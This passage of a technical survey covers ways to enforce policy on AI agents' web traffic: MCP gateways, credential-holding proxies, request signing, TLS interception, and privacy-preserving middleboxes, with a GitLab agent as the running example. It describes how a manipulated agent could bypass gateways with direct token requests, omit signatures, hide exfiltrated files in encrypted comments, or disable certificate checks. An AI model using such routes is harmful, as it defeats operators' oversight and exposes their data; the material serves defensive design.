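Rules on methods and paths don't help much when an agent uses MCP, because every tool call goes to the same path. The proxy Envoy traditionally made decisions based on headers, but it now also reads MCP messages (Avlasov and Hughberg, 2026, *Envoy*). This takes more memory than ordinary forwarding, in which a proxy can usually pass a body along in pieces. The tool's name may come at the end of a message, so Envoy may have to store the whole message before it can decide. Envoy limits how much it stores for each request so that huge messages don't exhaust its memory.

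Once a filter has extracted the method and the tool's name, Envoy's existing access rules can use them. In one example, an agent sorts issues on GitHub, whose tool server may offer dozens of tools. The gateway identifies the agent by its certificate and lets it use only three tools, which list issues, fetch an issue and fetch its comments. When the gateway refuses a call, it can reply with an error in MCP's format, which the agent can interpret more easily than a plain HTTP error.

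*Mandato* (2026), the gateway design that agents connect to as if it were the tool server, adds rules about arguments. An operator issues a mandate, a digitally signed document that names the agent, the person or organisation it acts for, the period of validity and the permitted calls. *Mandato* writes each permission, or grant, as

*g* = (τ, Π, κ, *q*)

where τ is the tool, Π is a set of conditions on its arguments, κ determines whether the call runs automatically, waits for a person's approval or fails, and *q* is an optional quota. For the GitLab agent, τ could be the commenting tool, Π could require project 5, κ could be "auto" and *q* could be twenty comments an hour.

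The gateway allows a call if the signatures are valid and some grant with κ set to "auto" covers it. If the only suitable grant requires confirmation, the gateway holds the call until a person decides. It refuses all other calls. As the paper states the rule, a grant that forbids a call does not override another that allows it, whereas in CrabTrap a refusal would take precedence. An operator therefore cannot write a broad grant with exceptions and has to keep each grant narrow.

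These decisions don't use a language model. The conditions can only test whether an argument is present, equals a value, belongs to a list, falls in a numerical range or, for identifiers, begins with certain characters. Decisions are therefore fast and easy to explain, but the conditions can't search a comment's text for quick actions.

Mandates also cover agents that start other agents, a case that Tran and colleagues found hard to handle with fixed rules. An agent can issue a sub-agent a mandate only if it is no broader than the agent's own. The new mandate cannot add tools, drop conditions, extend the period or make a call automatic if it previously needed confirmation. The gateway checks every mandate in the chain. If its list of revoked mandates is too old, it refuses calls until it gets a new list.

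*Mandato* describes a system still under construction and reports no measurements. Its targets include recording every call that reaches a tool server and keeping the delay added by 95% of automatic decisions to no more than 5% of the tool's median running time.

The claim that servers need no modification is true only of their code. To stop agents from bypassing the gateway, an administrator has to change each tool server's settings so that it requires a client certificate and accepts only the gateway's. A customer normally cannot do this on a server that another company hosts.

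Even when a tool server is locked, an agent that has a GitLab token and a network connection to GitLab can bypass it by sending GitLab a web request directly. *Mandato* describes its log as complete because every tool call passes through the gateway, but the log is complete only for calls made through MCP to the servers behind that gateway. Franceschi cites this limitation as a reason Brex did not rely on an MCP gateway.

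In Podala Narasimha's architecture, an agent can change the system only by calling a tool through the gateway. Network rules block the agent from reaching the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes, and the tool servers, rather than the agent, hold the credentials for that server. For each tool call, the gateway sends the identities of the agent and user, the tool name and its arguments to a separate policy engine.

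The arguments matter because they can make the same tool call routine or destructive. Changing the number of running copies of a program is normal maintenance, but setting the number to zero switches the program off. The sample policy always refuses zero and requires a person's approval for other changes of this kind in production. Each approval expires and applies only to that exact tool and those arguments, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different call. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of every tool's description. If a tool server later alters a description, perhaps to plant instructions in it, the gateway blocks the server until someone reviews the change.

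The Kubernetes API server then applies its own rule against setting the number to zero. Because the server makes this check itself, the rule protects the system even if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. However, the sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' own area, and tool servers make the changes under their own accounts. The operator has to extend the rule to those accounts, as the architecture specifies elsewhere. Kubernetes administrators can add rules like this, but customers of GitLab's public website have nothing as flexible. Podala Narasimha supports the design with four worked attack scenarios but reports no measured success rates.

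### Holding the credentials

A proxy beside the agent can achieve something similar for services that the company does not run. It keeps the real token and adds it to a request only after approving it. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains how this works for Hermes, the company's agent:

1. The agent's sandbox contains a placeholder where its software expects to find an API key.
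2. The software sends a request through the proxy, with the placeholder in the usual header.
3. The proxy checks the host against an allowlist and refuses the request if the host is missing.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again, forwards it to the service and logs it.

If planted text persuades the agent to reveal its keys, the attacker gets only a placeholder that is useless without the proxy. If the agent's software reaches the network without going through the proxy, the service receives the placeholder and rejects it as an invalid key. The operator therefore depends less on having blocked every route around the proxy.

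This protection covers only actions that require the key. An agent that finds another route out of the network can still send data to an unknown server that doesn't require one. An old internal database that accepts connections from anyone on the company network is also unprotected.

The method works for services that accept a fixed secret in a header or web address. Nous Research lists many model providers that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google AI Studio. GitHub and GitLab tokens work the same way, and Docker's sandboxes already support GitHub. The sandbox gets a placeholder, and the real GitHub token stays on the host machine, which can fetch it from a password manager when the proxy needs it.

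Simple replacement fails when the client uses the secret in a calculation. An Amazon Web Services client signs each request with its secret key and never sends the key itself, so the proxy has nothing to replace. Software that uses a Google Cloud service account has a similar problem, because it needs the account's key file to obtain temporary tokens. In the Nous Research system, an agent that uses these services needs the real secrets in its sandbox. The setup program warns about this, but the proxy can still start. A proxy could in principle compute the signatures itself, but it would need separate code for each scheme.

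Avlasov and Hughberg also recommend having the proxy insert users' tokens, and write that the risk of a compromised agent misusing or leaking a token is then "completely neutralized". This is roughly right about leaks but wrong about misuse, because a compromised agent can still send any request the proxy's rules allow, and the proxy will attach a valid token to it. If those rules check only the host, the proxy will attach a token to a request to add a deploy key and forward it.

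Anthropic's service for running Claude Code in the cloud uses a proxy both to check git operations and to supply the GitHub credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the git program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the operation, for example whether a push goes to the configured branch, before attaching the real GitHub token. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account. Anthropic advises customers who want narrower access to restrict the account on GitHub.

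Keeping all the keys in one proxy makes the proxy a more valuable target. Nous Research warns that its guarantee fails if an attacker steals the private key the proxy uses for its certificates, or redirects the sandbox's traffic to a different proxy. Operators also have to decide what happens when the proxy stops working. By default, Hermes refuses to start a sandbox if its proxy is enabled but not running, because the alternative is to put the real keys back in the sandbox.

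For the GitLab agent, the four designs give the results below. The tool gateway's row assumes the operator has granted only the tools for reading and writing comments, and only for project 5.

| Design | Read comments | Post a comment | Add a deploy key | Delete the project | Request that avoids the enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination control | allow | allow | allow | allow | GitLab accepts the agent's token |
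| Request control | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | GitLab accepts the agent's token |
| Tool gateway | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | GitLab accepts it if the agent holds a token |
| Credential-holding proxy that checks only the host | allow | allow | allow | allow | GitLab rejects the placeholder |
| Credential-holding proxy that also checks method and path | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | GitLab rejects the placeholder |

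A customer of GitLab's public website can use the last combination without GitLab's help if the customer controls the machine that runs the agent.

### Enforcing in front of the service

A company that runs its own copy of GitLab can instead put the policy in a reverse proxy, which receives every request to GitLab regardless of its route. Websites often rent this function from a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers receive requests for many sites. The proxy also receives requests from human maintainers, who are entitled to add deploy keys, so the policy must be changed to apply its strict rules only to the agent.

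The easiest way for a proxy to recognize an agent's requests is to give the agent its own GitLab account, so that its token identifies it. But many agents act through an employee's account or browser, and their requests carry the employee's credentials. The proxy then needs another sign that an agent sent the request. Browsers and agents describe themselves in the User-Agent header, but a client can write anything there. IP addresses are not much more reliable, since many customers of a cloud provider share the same address ranges.

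The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth on this problem. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent adds three headers to each request, containing the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The service, or a reverse proxy in front of it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It can cache the key for later requests.

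A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major note that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't identify a human user.

A signature may cover only the name of the host and the address of the key. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a signature can then attach it to a request with a different method, path or body on the same host until it expires. The draft recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours. A signature made for reading comments could therefore accompany a request to delete the project, although the sender would also need a valid GitLab token. A proxy that applies rules about operations should require signatures that cover the method and path. To protect the text of a comment as well, the agent must include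 a checksum of the body and sign it.

In October 2025, Patton, a Cloudflare engineer, asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether signatures of this kind were secure enough (Patton, 2025). Patton and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would not work on another connection. The current draft works only at the level of web requests. One advantage is that a signature still works after proxies forward the request, even though each proxy opens a new TLS connection.

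The standard is still at an early stage. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explanatory page on a personal website, the working group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. The IETF's document history shows that the group did not adopt the draft until 1 September. Cloudflare already verifies such signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, according to the same website.

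For the company with its own GitLab, signatures would let the reverse proxy distinguish some of an agent's requests from those of the employee whose account it uses. The proxy would apply the strict rules to any request that carries both the employee's token and a valid signature from the agent's provider. A request with only the token might come from the employee or from an agent that does not sign, and Meunier and Major stress that the recipient can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

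This gives an agent an incentive to leave the signature out, because it would have more permissions without one. The protocol is meant for honest clients that want services to recognise them, so signatures are better suited to granting extra access than to restricting it. A company could still use them to restrict its own agents if a forward proxy signed everything the agents sent and they had no other route out of the network.

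*terms.txt* (2026) proposes a system in which a website marks certain paths as protected and refuses unsigned requests for them. The refusal includes an instruction to sign the request and try again. The signed request must also declare a purpose, such as search or AI training, and can include evidence that a user delegated the task to the agent. The signature shows who declared the purpose but not whether the declaration is true. The scheme would also be hard to use for GitLab's comments and keys, because people's browsers use the same service and do not normally sign requests.

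*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". The agent would still have to declare whom it represents, on what scale and for what purpose, but a service would not restrict it merely for being an agent. That may be reasonable for reading public websites, but it would not satisfy the operator in the GitLab example, because a maintainer is allowed to add deploy keys and the agent would inherit that right.

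## What encryption hides from an enforcement point

TLS hides the methods and paths that the GitLab policy refers to. Rules about destinations need much less information, but newer protocols also hide the host names that those rules depend on.

### One request under five protocols

Suppose the agent comments on issue 11 by sending `POST /projects/5/issues/11/notes` to `gitlab.example.com`. Its software looks up the IP address through DNS, connects, and starts the TLS handshake with a ClientHello message. This message normally includes the host name in plain text, in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, because a server that hosts many websites needs the name to select the right certificate. The certificate also contains the name.

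The table lists what a device on the path can see if it only watches the traffic and has no keys. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the SNI field, and encrypted name lookup hides DNS queries. QUIC is a newer transport protocol that replaces TCP for some web traffic.

| Information | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with ECH | TLS 1.3 with encrypted name lookup | QUIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address of the service | visible | visible | visible | visible | visible |
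| Host name in the DNS lookup | visible | visible | visible | hidden | visible |
| Host name in the ClientHello | visible | visible | hidden behind the provider's public name | visible | visible after decoding |
| Host name in the certificate | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Method, path and access token | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Body | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
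| Approximate size and timing | visible | visible | visible | visible | visible |

The method, path and body rows are the same in every column, so the newer protocols mainly affect egress allowlists. The two headers MCP added for intermediaries are also inside the encrypted session.

QUIC runs over UDP and uses the TLS 1.3 handshake. It encrypts its first packets, but anyone who sees them can compute their keys, so a device that can parse QUIC can still read the host name unless the client uses ECH. An operator whose proxy handles only TCP can block QUIC, and most clients will then fall back to TCP.

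In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) sent simulated MCP traffic past standard network sensors. Without decryption, the sensors recorded addresses, ports, handshakes, and traffic volume and timing. A fingerprint computed from the ClientHello also showed that the traffic came from a program rather than a browser. When Sohail added an intercepting proxy that the client was configured to trust, the sensors could read MCP method names and arguments, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

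TLS 1.3 now carries most web traffic. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of HTTPS connections use it, and adds, without giving a share, that QUIC is displacing TCP for high-throughput applications. Support among servers has grown more slowly. *Zombie*, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, reports that 60% of HTTPS servers supported TLS 1.3 five years after the 2018 standard. Both figures can be right because a few busy services account for a large share of connections.

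ECH is at an earlier stage, since the IETF published the standard only in March 2026. Both the client and the service's provider must support it. Many agents send requests through programming libraries, which often adopt such features later than browsers, so agents probably use ECH less than people who browse the web do.

Size and timing give some hints about a request. A large upload looks different from a short comment, but a comment can be the same length as a public key, and several requests may share one connection. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise websites and programs from such patterns, but the patterns shift as protocols change. According to *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026), handshakes that add protection against quantum computers can alter the features these classifiers use. Traffic patterns may help a company notice an agent it did not know about, but they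 are too unreliable to use for refusing individual requests.

### Hiding the name of the service

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls the SNI field perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. With ECH, the client gets a public key from the service's provider, usually through DNS, and prepares two ClientHello messages. The client encrypts the inner one, which contains the true host name, with the provider's key. The outer one contains harmless values, such as a public name for the provider, and carries the encrypted inner one. The provider decrypts the inner message, and the handshake continues with the true host.

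An observer can then tell which provider the client contacted but not which of that provider's websites. If one provider serves both GitLab and a stranger's server, a firewall that relies on the ClientHello can no longer allow GitLab and block the other server. This is deliberate, and Rescorla and colleagues give a middlebox that filters on plaintext packet contents as an example of a passive attacker.

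ECH achieves little if the client sends its DNS lookup in plain text, because the lookup contains the name that ECH hides. Encrypted lookups hide the name there too, but they also bypass any filtering by the local DNS server. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues) describes Mozilla's attempted compromise, a special domain name that a local network can use to make clients return to unencrypted lookups. The paper objects that this lets any network silently turn off the encryption.

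An operator who controls the agent's machine can recover the host name that ECH hides in several ways. The simplest is to make the agent's software request each connection by host name through a forward proxy. The proxy reads the name from that request, but it cannot confirm that the encrypted handshake names the same host. The operator can also disable ECH by policy, or run the agent's DNS server and omit the keys that ECH needs from its responses.

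A network owner who does not control the machine mostly cannot use these options. Blocking every handshake that contains the ECH field could also block clients that are not using ECH, because they may send a dummy version of the field to make real use less conspicuous.

### How TLS interception works

To read the request itself, a proxy has to be one end of the encrypted session. *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) explains that TLS supports exactly two parties and has no way to add a third. The proxy therefore usually sets up two separate sessions, posing as the service in the first and acting as an ordinary client in the second.

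The client would normally detect the impostor. It accepts a certificate only if a certificate authority that it trusts has signed it, and it keeps a list of those authorities in a trust store. The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority, which is essentially a pair of keys and a root certificate, and adds the root certificate to the agent's trust store. The proxy keeps the private key. For the GitLab comment, interception then works like this:

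1. The agent's software opens a connection to `gitlab.example.com`, which reaches the proxy because of the software's proxy setting or because the network redirects it.
2. The proxy opens its own TLS session with GitLab and checks GitLab's real certificate.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for `gitlab.example.com` and signs it with the private authority's key. It can keep the certificate for later connections to the same host.
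4. The agent's software checks that the name is right and that a trusted authority signed the certificate. Both checks succeed, so it completes the first session with the proxy.
5. The proxy decrypts the request, reads the method, path and body, and applies the policy.
6. If the policy allows the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to GitLab through the second session. GitLab's reply returns the same way, so the proxy can also read the comments that the agent is about to read.

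CrabTrap and several other agent-control systems depend on this procedure. Interception also works with ECH. A proxy that cannot read the encrypted inner message replies as if it were the host named in the outer message. According to Rescorla and colleagues, a client that accepts the proxy's certificate for that host may then retry, but a proxy without such a certificate cannot forge a signal to disable ECH.

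Naylor and colleagues criticise interception because the client can verify only its session with the proxy. The agent's software cannot tell whether the proxy checked GitLab's certificate or properly encrypted its own session with GitLab, so a careless proxy can weaken the connection undetected by the client. The proxy can also read and change everything, even if it needs only the request path.

### Ordinary reasons why interception fails

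Some programs reject the proxy's certificate even though nobody is trying to avoid inspection. A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates or keys for a service, whatever the trust store contains. Developers add pinning to protect users from attackers who trick or compromise a certificate authority, and the program cannot distinguish such an attack from a company's proxy. The operator has to either block the program or let its connections through uninspected, with only the destination rule applied to them.

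Some services require a client certificate, and the client proves its identity by signing a record of the handshake with the matching private key. The agent's signature covers its session with the proxy, so the proxy cannot reuse it in the session with the service. The operator can solve this by moving the key and certificate to the proxy, much as a credential-holding proxy keeps the real GitLab token.

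The most common difficulty for agents is probably that many programs have their own trust stores. An operating system provides a shared list of trusted certificate authorities, but Java, Node.js and Python's `requests` library normally use their own. A coding agent may use all three in one task. If the operator adds the root certificate only to the system's list, the agent may be able to fetch a web page but fail to install a package.

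Preparing an agent's environment for interception therefore takes several steps:

- Add the root certificate to the operating system's trust store.
- Point programs with separate stores to it, for example with the variables `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` for Node.js and `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` for `requests`, and import it into Java's store.
- Keep the authority's private key in the proxy, out of the agent's reach.
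- Test each tool that the agent uses, because a missing certificate often shows up only as a failed connection.

An agent that gets certificate errors may try to fix them by turning off certificate checks, which many command-line tools allow. The proxy can still read the requests, but the tool will now accept any certificate, so someone between the agent and the proxy could impersonate the proxy.

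Interception also removes only one layer of encryption. *CUSTOS* (2026) points out that a proxy cannot read a payload that an application has encrypted separately before handing it to TLS. This matters more for rules that search text than for rules that check a request's method and path. To add a deploy key, an agent has to send GitLab a request that GitLab understands, so the method and path must be readable once the proxy has removed TLS. But a comment can contain any text. A manipulated agent that can run code could encrypt a confidential file and post the result as a comment, and a search for confidential phrases would find nothing.

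### Where an operator can read the traffic

An operator who places the enforcement point beside the agent controls the trust store and can read most requests. A reverse proxy in front of the service can read requests without an added certificate authority because it holds a genuine certificate for the service and the matching private key. A device in the middle of the path can read requests only if one endpoint is configured to allow it, for example when the company manages the agent's laptop and has installed its root certificate there. The network's owner cannot install that certificate when the agent runs on a visitor's laptop or in its maker's cloud.

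Linux also allows traffic to be read beside the agent, just before encryption. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) attaches a small program to the function that hands data to the TLS library. When the agent's software writes to an encrypted connection, the program copies the plaintext to a checker, and an interceptor holds the encrypted data until the checker has scored the plaintext. The TLS session still runs from the agent to the real service with the real certificate, so no added certificate authority is needed, and pinning and client certificates should continue to work.

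Gopalakrishna demonstrated the method with three common ways of building TLS into a program. In each demonstration, the agent sent a harmless request and then, over the same connection, one that would have leaked data. Only the harmless request reached the server. A check made only at the start of each connection would have let both through. Holding new connections until a verifier approved them added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection in a test on a single machine. That figure excludes the time needed to judge the content of requests, for which the prototype has only a placeholder classifier.

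This method requires the operator to control the kernel of the machine where the agent runs, so it doesn't work for a hosted agent. It also depends on finding the right function in each program. If an agent wrote its own encryption code, the checker would get no plaintext, and a strict interceptor would have to hold that traffic indefinitely.

### The dispute over visibility in TLS 1.3

Companies used to be able to read traffic to their own servers without interception. In one common mode of TLS 1.2, the client encrypted a secret with the server's long-term public key, and both sides derived the session's keys from that secret. A monitoring device with a copy of the server's private key could decrypt a recording of the session, immediately or years later. The device worked on a copy of the traffic, so it added no delay and could not break the connection.

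TLS 1.3 removed this mode. The client and server normally create temporary keys for each session and then discard them, and the server's long-term key only proves the server's identity. Neither a thief who steals the long-term key nor a company's own monitoring device can therefore use it to decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy. *CUSTOS* explains that later decryption requires secrets exported during the connection or recovered from an endpoint's memory.

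While the IETF was designing TLS 1.3, banks and other large companies asked it to keep the old key-exchange mode or provide an equivalent. Opponents replied that the old mode exposed years of traffic if a single key leaked, and that a feature for reading other parties' sessions would also be used outside company data centres. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018 without such a feature. The same year, ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant in which a server reuses its key-exchange key, so that a monitoring device with a copy of the key can decrypt the sessions.

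The companies had a real need to inspect traffic. NIST's *Now Available*, an announcement from the US standards institute, lists intrusion detection, troubleshooting and fraud monitoring among the controls that depend on it. In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a draft of NIST's guidance, Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) write that companies can stay with TLS 1.2 or adopt TLS 1.3 with another way to inspect traffic. They built several systems that do this while complying with the standard. Their approaches include limiting how long a server may reuse a key-exchange key, passing session keys to a monitoring device, and interception, which they call "break and inspect".

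The guidance did not end the disagreement. Replying to an earlier draft on the IETF's TLS mailing list in 2024, Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, argued that companies must meet any visibility requirements within the endpoints, using authentication and exposing as little data as possible. *Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018) had taken a middle position, accepting middleboxes if they are visible to both endpoints and each endpoint's security policy allows them. In a school or company, someone other than the user may set that policy, but the user must still know about it.

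NIST's final guide covers application servers in data centres that the enterprise controls. A company that runs its own copy of GitLab could follow it by exporting session keys from the server and recording what agents did there. The guide does not help with GitLab's public website. Customers could not passively decrypt that traffic even under TLS 1.2, because they never had the site's private key. Passive decryption is also poorly suited to enforcement, because a device that reads a copy of the traffic can report that a project was deleted but is badly placed to prevent the deletion.

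### BlindBox: searching encrypted traffic

An intercepting proxy can read everything in the traffic, including access tokens and confidential text. Since 2015, researchers have looked for ways to let a middlebox enforce a rule while learning less. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) lets a middlebox search encrypted traffic for forbidden strings.

The two endpoints carry out an ordinary handshake and derive an extra key from it. The middlebox then obtains each search string encrypted under that key, through a cryptographic exchange that hides the key from the middlebox and the strings from the endpoints. When the sender transmits data, it also splits the text into short pieces, or tokens, and encrypts each one separately. The middlebox compares these encrypted tokens with its encrypted strings, which reveals where a string occurs but almost nothing about the rest of the text. The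 receiver checks that the tokens match the data, which stops a dishonest sender from substituting harmless ones.

Searching for single strings was enough for parental filters and for finding watermarks in documents, but it covered at most 5% of the rules in the intrusion-detection collections that Sherry and colleagues examined. Supporting rules with several strings raised coverage to between 29% and 67%. To support the remaining rules, a third version of the protocol hides the session key in the encrypted tokens so that the middlebox can recover it only after a match. The middlebox can then decrypt the traffic and examine it in full.

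Searching ran at 166 megabits per second, about twice the speed of the standard program Snort on unencrypted traffic. But preparing a connection with 3,000 rules took 97 seconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for an ordinary handshake. The tokens also multiplied the data sent for a typical web page by 2.5 or 4, depending on how the sender split the text.

BlindBox fits the GitLab policy poorly because it looks for known bad strings, whereas the policy lists permitted requests and refuses everything else. A rule could block the string `deploy_keys`, but it would have to check the string's position to avoid blocking comments that merely mention it. Both the agent's software and GitLab would need the new protocol, and at least one of them must be honest, as GitLab presumably would be. But if a manipulated agent sends stolen code to an attacker's server, both ends can cooperate to encrypt it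 in a way the middlebox cannot search.

Later work has focused on the slow preparation of rules. *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new way to generate the encrypted rules, but the system is still of the same type.

### Multi-context TLS: sharing part of a session

Multi-context TLS (mcTLS), designed by Naylor and colleagues, lets the endpoints give a middlebox the keys to only part of a session. It divides the data into contexts, each with its own keys. A web request and its reply would typically use four contexts, for the headers and body in each direction. A middlebox with a context's reading key can read the data, but it needs a separate writing key to change the data without detection.

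The client lists the middleboxes and their proposed permissions in its first message. Client and server then each create half of every context key and send their halves to the middleboxes that should have access. A middlebox needs both halves, so it can read a context only if both ends agree. A bank could refuse all inspection of its customers' sessions by withholding its halves.

This division suits the GitLab policy, which uses only the method and path. A proxy that could read only the request headers would see both, while the text of comments stayed private. It would also see the access token, which is in a header, unless the endpoints gave each header its own context. Naylor and colleagues tested such a fine division and found that pages loaded about as quickly as with fewer contexts.

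The other overheads were moderate. In tests with a modified TLS library, a server handled 23% to 35% fewer new connections per second than with ordinary TLS, mainly because it had to distribute more keys. A middlebox handled 45% to 75% more than with interception because it no longer took part in two full handshakes. Adding mcTLS to a Ruby library took fewer than 250 lines of code.

The main obstacle to using mcTLS is that the service has to install it. A company that could persuade GitLab to do so might as well ask for narrower tokens, which GitLab now offers. On a system that the company cannot modify, mcTLS would have to run in a reverse proxy, which could enforce the policy without mcTLS.

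Naylor and colleagues also describe a proposal from Google that leaves the server unchanged. The client sets up a normal session with the server and passes the session key to the proxy before sending any data. The proxy can read everything, as it can with interception, but the client checks the server's real certificate itself.

### Zero-knowledge middleboxes: proving that a request complies

In 2022, Grubbs and colleagues proposed a method that also works with unmodified servers and reveals far less. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. The client proves that its encrypted request complies with the network's policy, and the middlebox checks the proof and forwards the request without decrypting it.

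In the GitLab example, the agent's software would download the policy, set up a normal TLS 1.3 session and encrypt the request. It would then compute a proof that the encrypted data, once decrypted with the session's key, begins with a permitted method and path. The middlebox would drop any request that lacked a valid proof.

The difficult part is stopping the client from encrypting one message and proving something about another. The encryption in TLS 1.3 does not prevent this by itself, because a client that can choose the key may be able to make the same encrypted data decrypt to two different messages. Grubbs and colleagues observed that the handshake messages and the encrypted data together allow only one decryption. Their proofs therefore also show that the client used the key from that handshake.

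The client took about 14 seconds on a good processor to compute the proof at the start of a connection, and 3 to 8 seconds for each later one. It also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data. The middlebox needed only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof. Grubbs and colleagues considered this close to practical for DNS lookups over a long-lived connection, but not for many other uses. An agent that waits several seconds for its model between requests would tolerate the delay better than a person loading a web page, although a busy agent would still need a lot of computing power.

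Zombie, a later system by Zhang and colleagues, reduced the delay. The client does the part of each proof that takes the most computation while it is idle, before it knows what it will send. It can do this because TLS 1.3 combines the message with a stream of pseudorandom bytes that does not depend on the message. The added delay for a DNS lookup fell to less than 300 milliseconds. The middlebox could check about 380 small packets per second, too few to check all the traffic on a network. Searching for text patterns added 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte, or up to a second for a 500-byte comment.

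Zombie can also forward traffic immediately and check the proof afterwards, which adds no delay. That may be acceptable for DNS lookups, but a request to delete a project could take effect before the proof is checked. An operator who wanted to prevent such actions would have to accept the delay.

The methods differ in what they require from each end:

| Method | Agent's side | Service's side | What the enforcement point can read |
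|---|---|---|---|
| TLS interception | Root certificate in every trust store | No change | Everything |
| Reading at the TLS library | Control of the machine's kernel | No change | Everything the agent sends through a supported library |
| Passing on the session key | Software that exports the key | No change | Everything |
| BlindBox | New protocol | New protocol | Matching strings, or the whole session after a match |
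| Multi-context TLS | New TLS library | New TLS library and consent | The parts that both ends agree to share |
| Zero-knowledge middlebox | Software that computes proofs | No change | Only whether the request complies |

An operator who runs both the agent and the proxy is usually entitled to read the agent's traffic, so interception is the obvious choice even though it gives the proxy broad access. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful when the agent and the network belong to different parties. For example, a consultant's agent might work inside a client's network while handling other clients' confidential data. The client could require proof that the agent sends only permitted requests, without making the consultant install the client's certificate authority. The proof would cover only requests that pass through the client's middlebox, and Grubbs and colleagues do not try to stop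 users from hiding their traffic inside other encrypted connections.

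## Controlled tests of agents behind an enforcement point

Several research groups have put agents behind an enforcement point, attacked them and counted the attacks that still worked. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful effect despite the defence. A defence can score well on this measure by refusing everything, so the better studies also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

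### CELLMATE and the agent sitemap

A browser agent operates websites as a person does, by clicking and typing. Rules about clicks are hard to write because the same click can open a harmless tab or confirm a payment. CELLMATE, a sandbox for browser agents released in December 2025, instead checks the web requests that the clicks cause. The rationale is that an agent can change something on a website only if the browser eventually sends a request to the site's server.

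CELLMATE bridges the semantic gap between these requests and the user's intentions with an agent sitemap, a file that lists a website's security-relevant requests and gives the meaning of each. Part of the designers' sitemap for Amazon looks like this, with the host name left off:

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET `/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart |
| POST `/cart*` | UpdateCart |
| POST `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder |

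Website developers or other trusted people then write a library of policies for the named actions, such as "allow ViewCart". When a user sets a task, a language model predicts which websites the agent will need and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. The user confirms the selection, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. The model receives only the user's prompt and the policy descriptions, so text planted on a web page cannot influence which policies it selects.

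CELLMATE is a Chrome extension. Its designers note that a proxy outside the browser would control traffic more firmly, whereas the extension depends on other privileged extensions not interfering with requests. However, the extension can read the page as well as the request, which some rules require.

### A fifty-dollar limit

Suppose a user asks the agent to look at an Amazon shopping cart and check out if the total is no more than $50. CELLMATE handles the task as follows:

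1. The language model selects a policy that allows ViewCart and another that allows PlaceOrder on the condition that the total does not exceed 50.
2. The user confirms both policies and the amount.
3. When the agent opens the checkout page, the extension reads the total from a position in the page that the sitemap specifies, and stores it.
4. The agent clicks the order button, and the browser sends a POST request to the address for placing orders.
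5. The extension recognises the request as PlaceOrder, compares the stored total with 50, and sends or blocks the request.

The third step is necessary because Amazon's order request does not contain the total. A device that inspected only outgoing requests could detect an order but could not distinguish a $5 order from a $5,000 one. An intercepting proxy could also search the replies for the total, but if a script in the page calculated it, the proxy would have to do the calculation itself.

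COBRA, a later system for browser agents, has the same difficulty. When a price never appears in a request, COBRA has to read it from the screen, where it may confuse the site's price with a similar one in an advertisement or customer review (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*). CELLMATE avoids this confusion by reading the total from a fixed position in the page's structure, but a redesign can move the total. The stored total can also be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, so CELLMATE slows the agent down to give the page time to update.

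Even when the order total is accurate, a rule that checks each order separately against a $50 limit would let an agent place two $49 orders and spend $98. Limiting spending across the whole task, as the user intended, requires the enforcement point to keep a record of earlier orders. CELLMATE therefore has an optional counter, which lets a policy allow PlaceOrder only once. The counter records requests rather than completed purchases, so an order that failed because of a declined card would presumably use up the allowance. For a user who wanted several small purchases, a running sum would be more suitable, since it would refuse the second $49 order for bringing the total to $98.

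### Tests on GitLab

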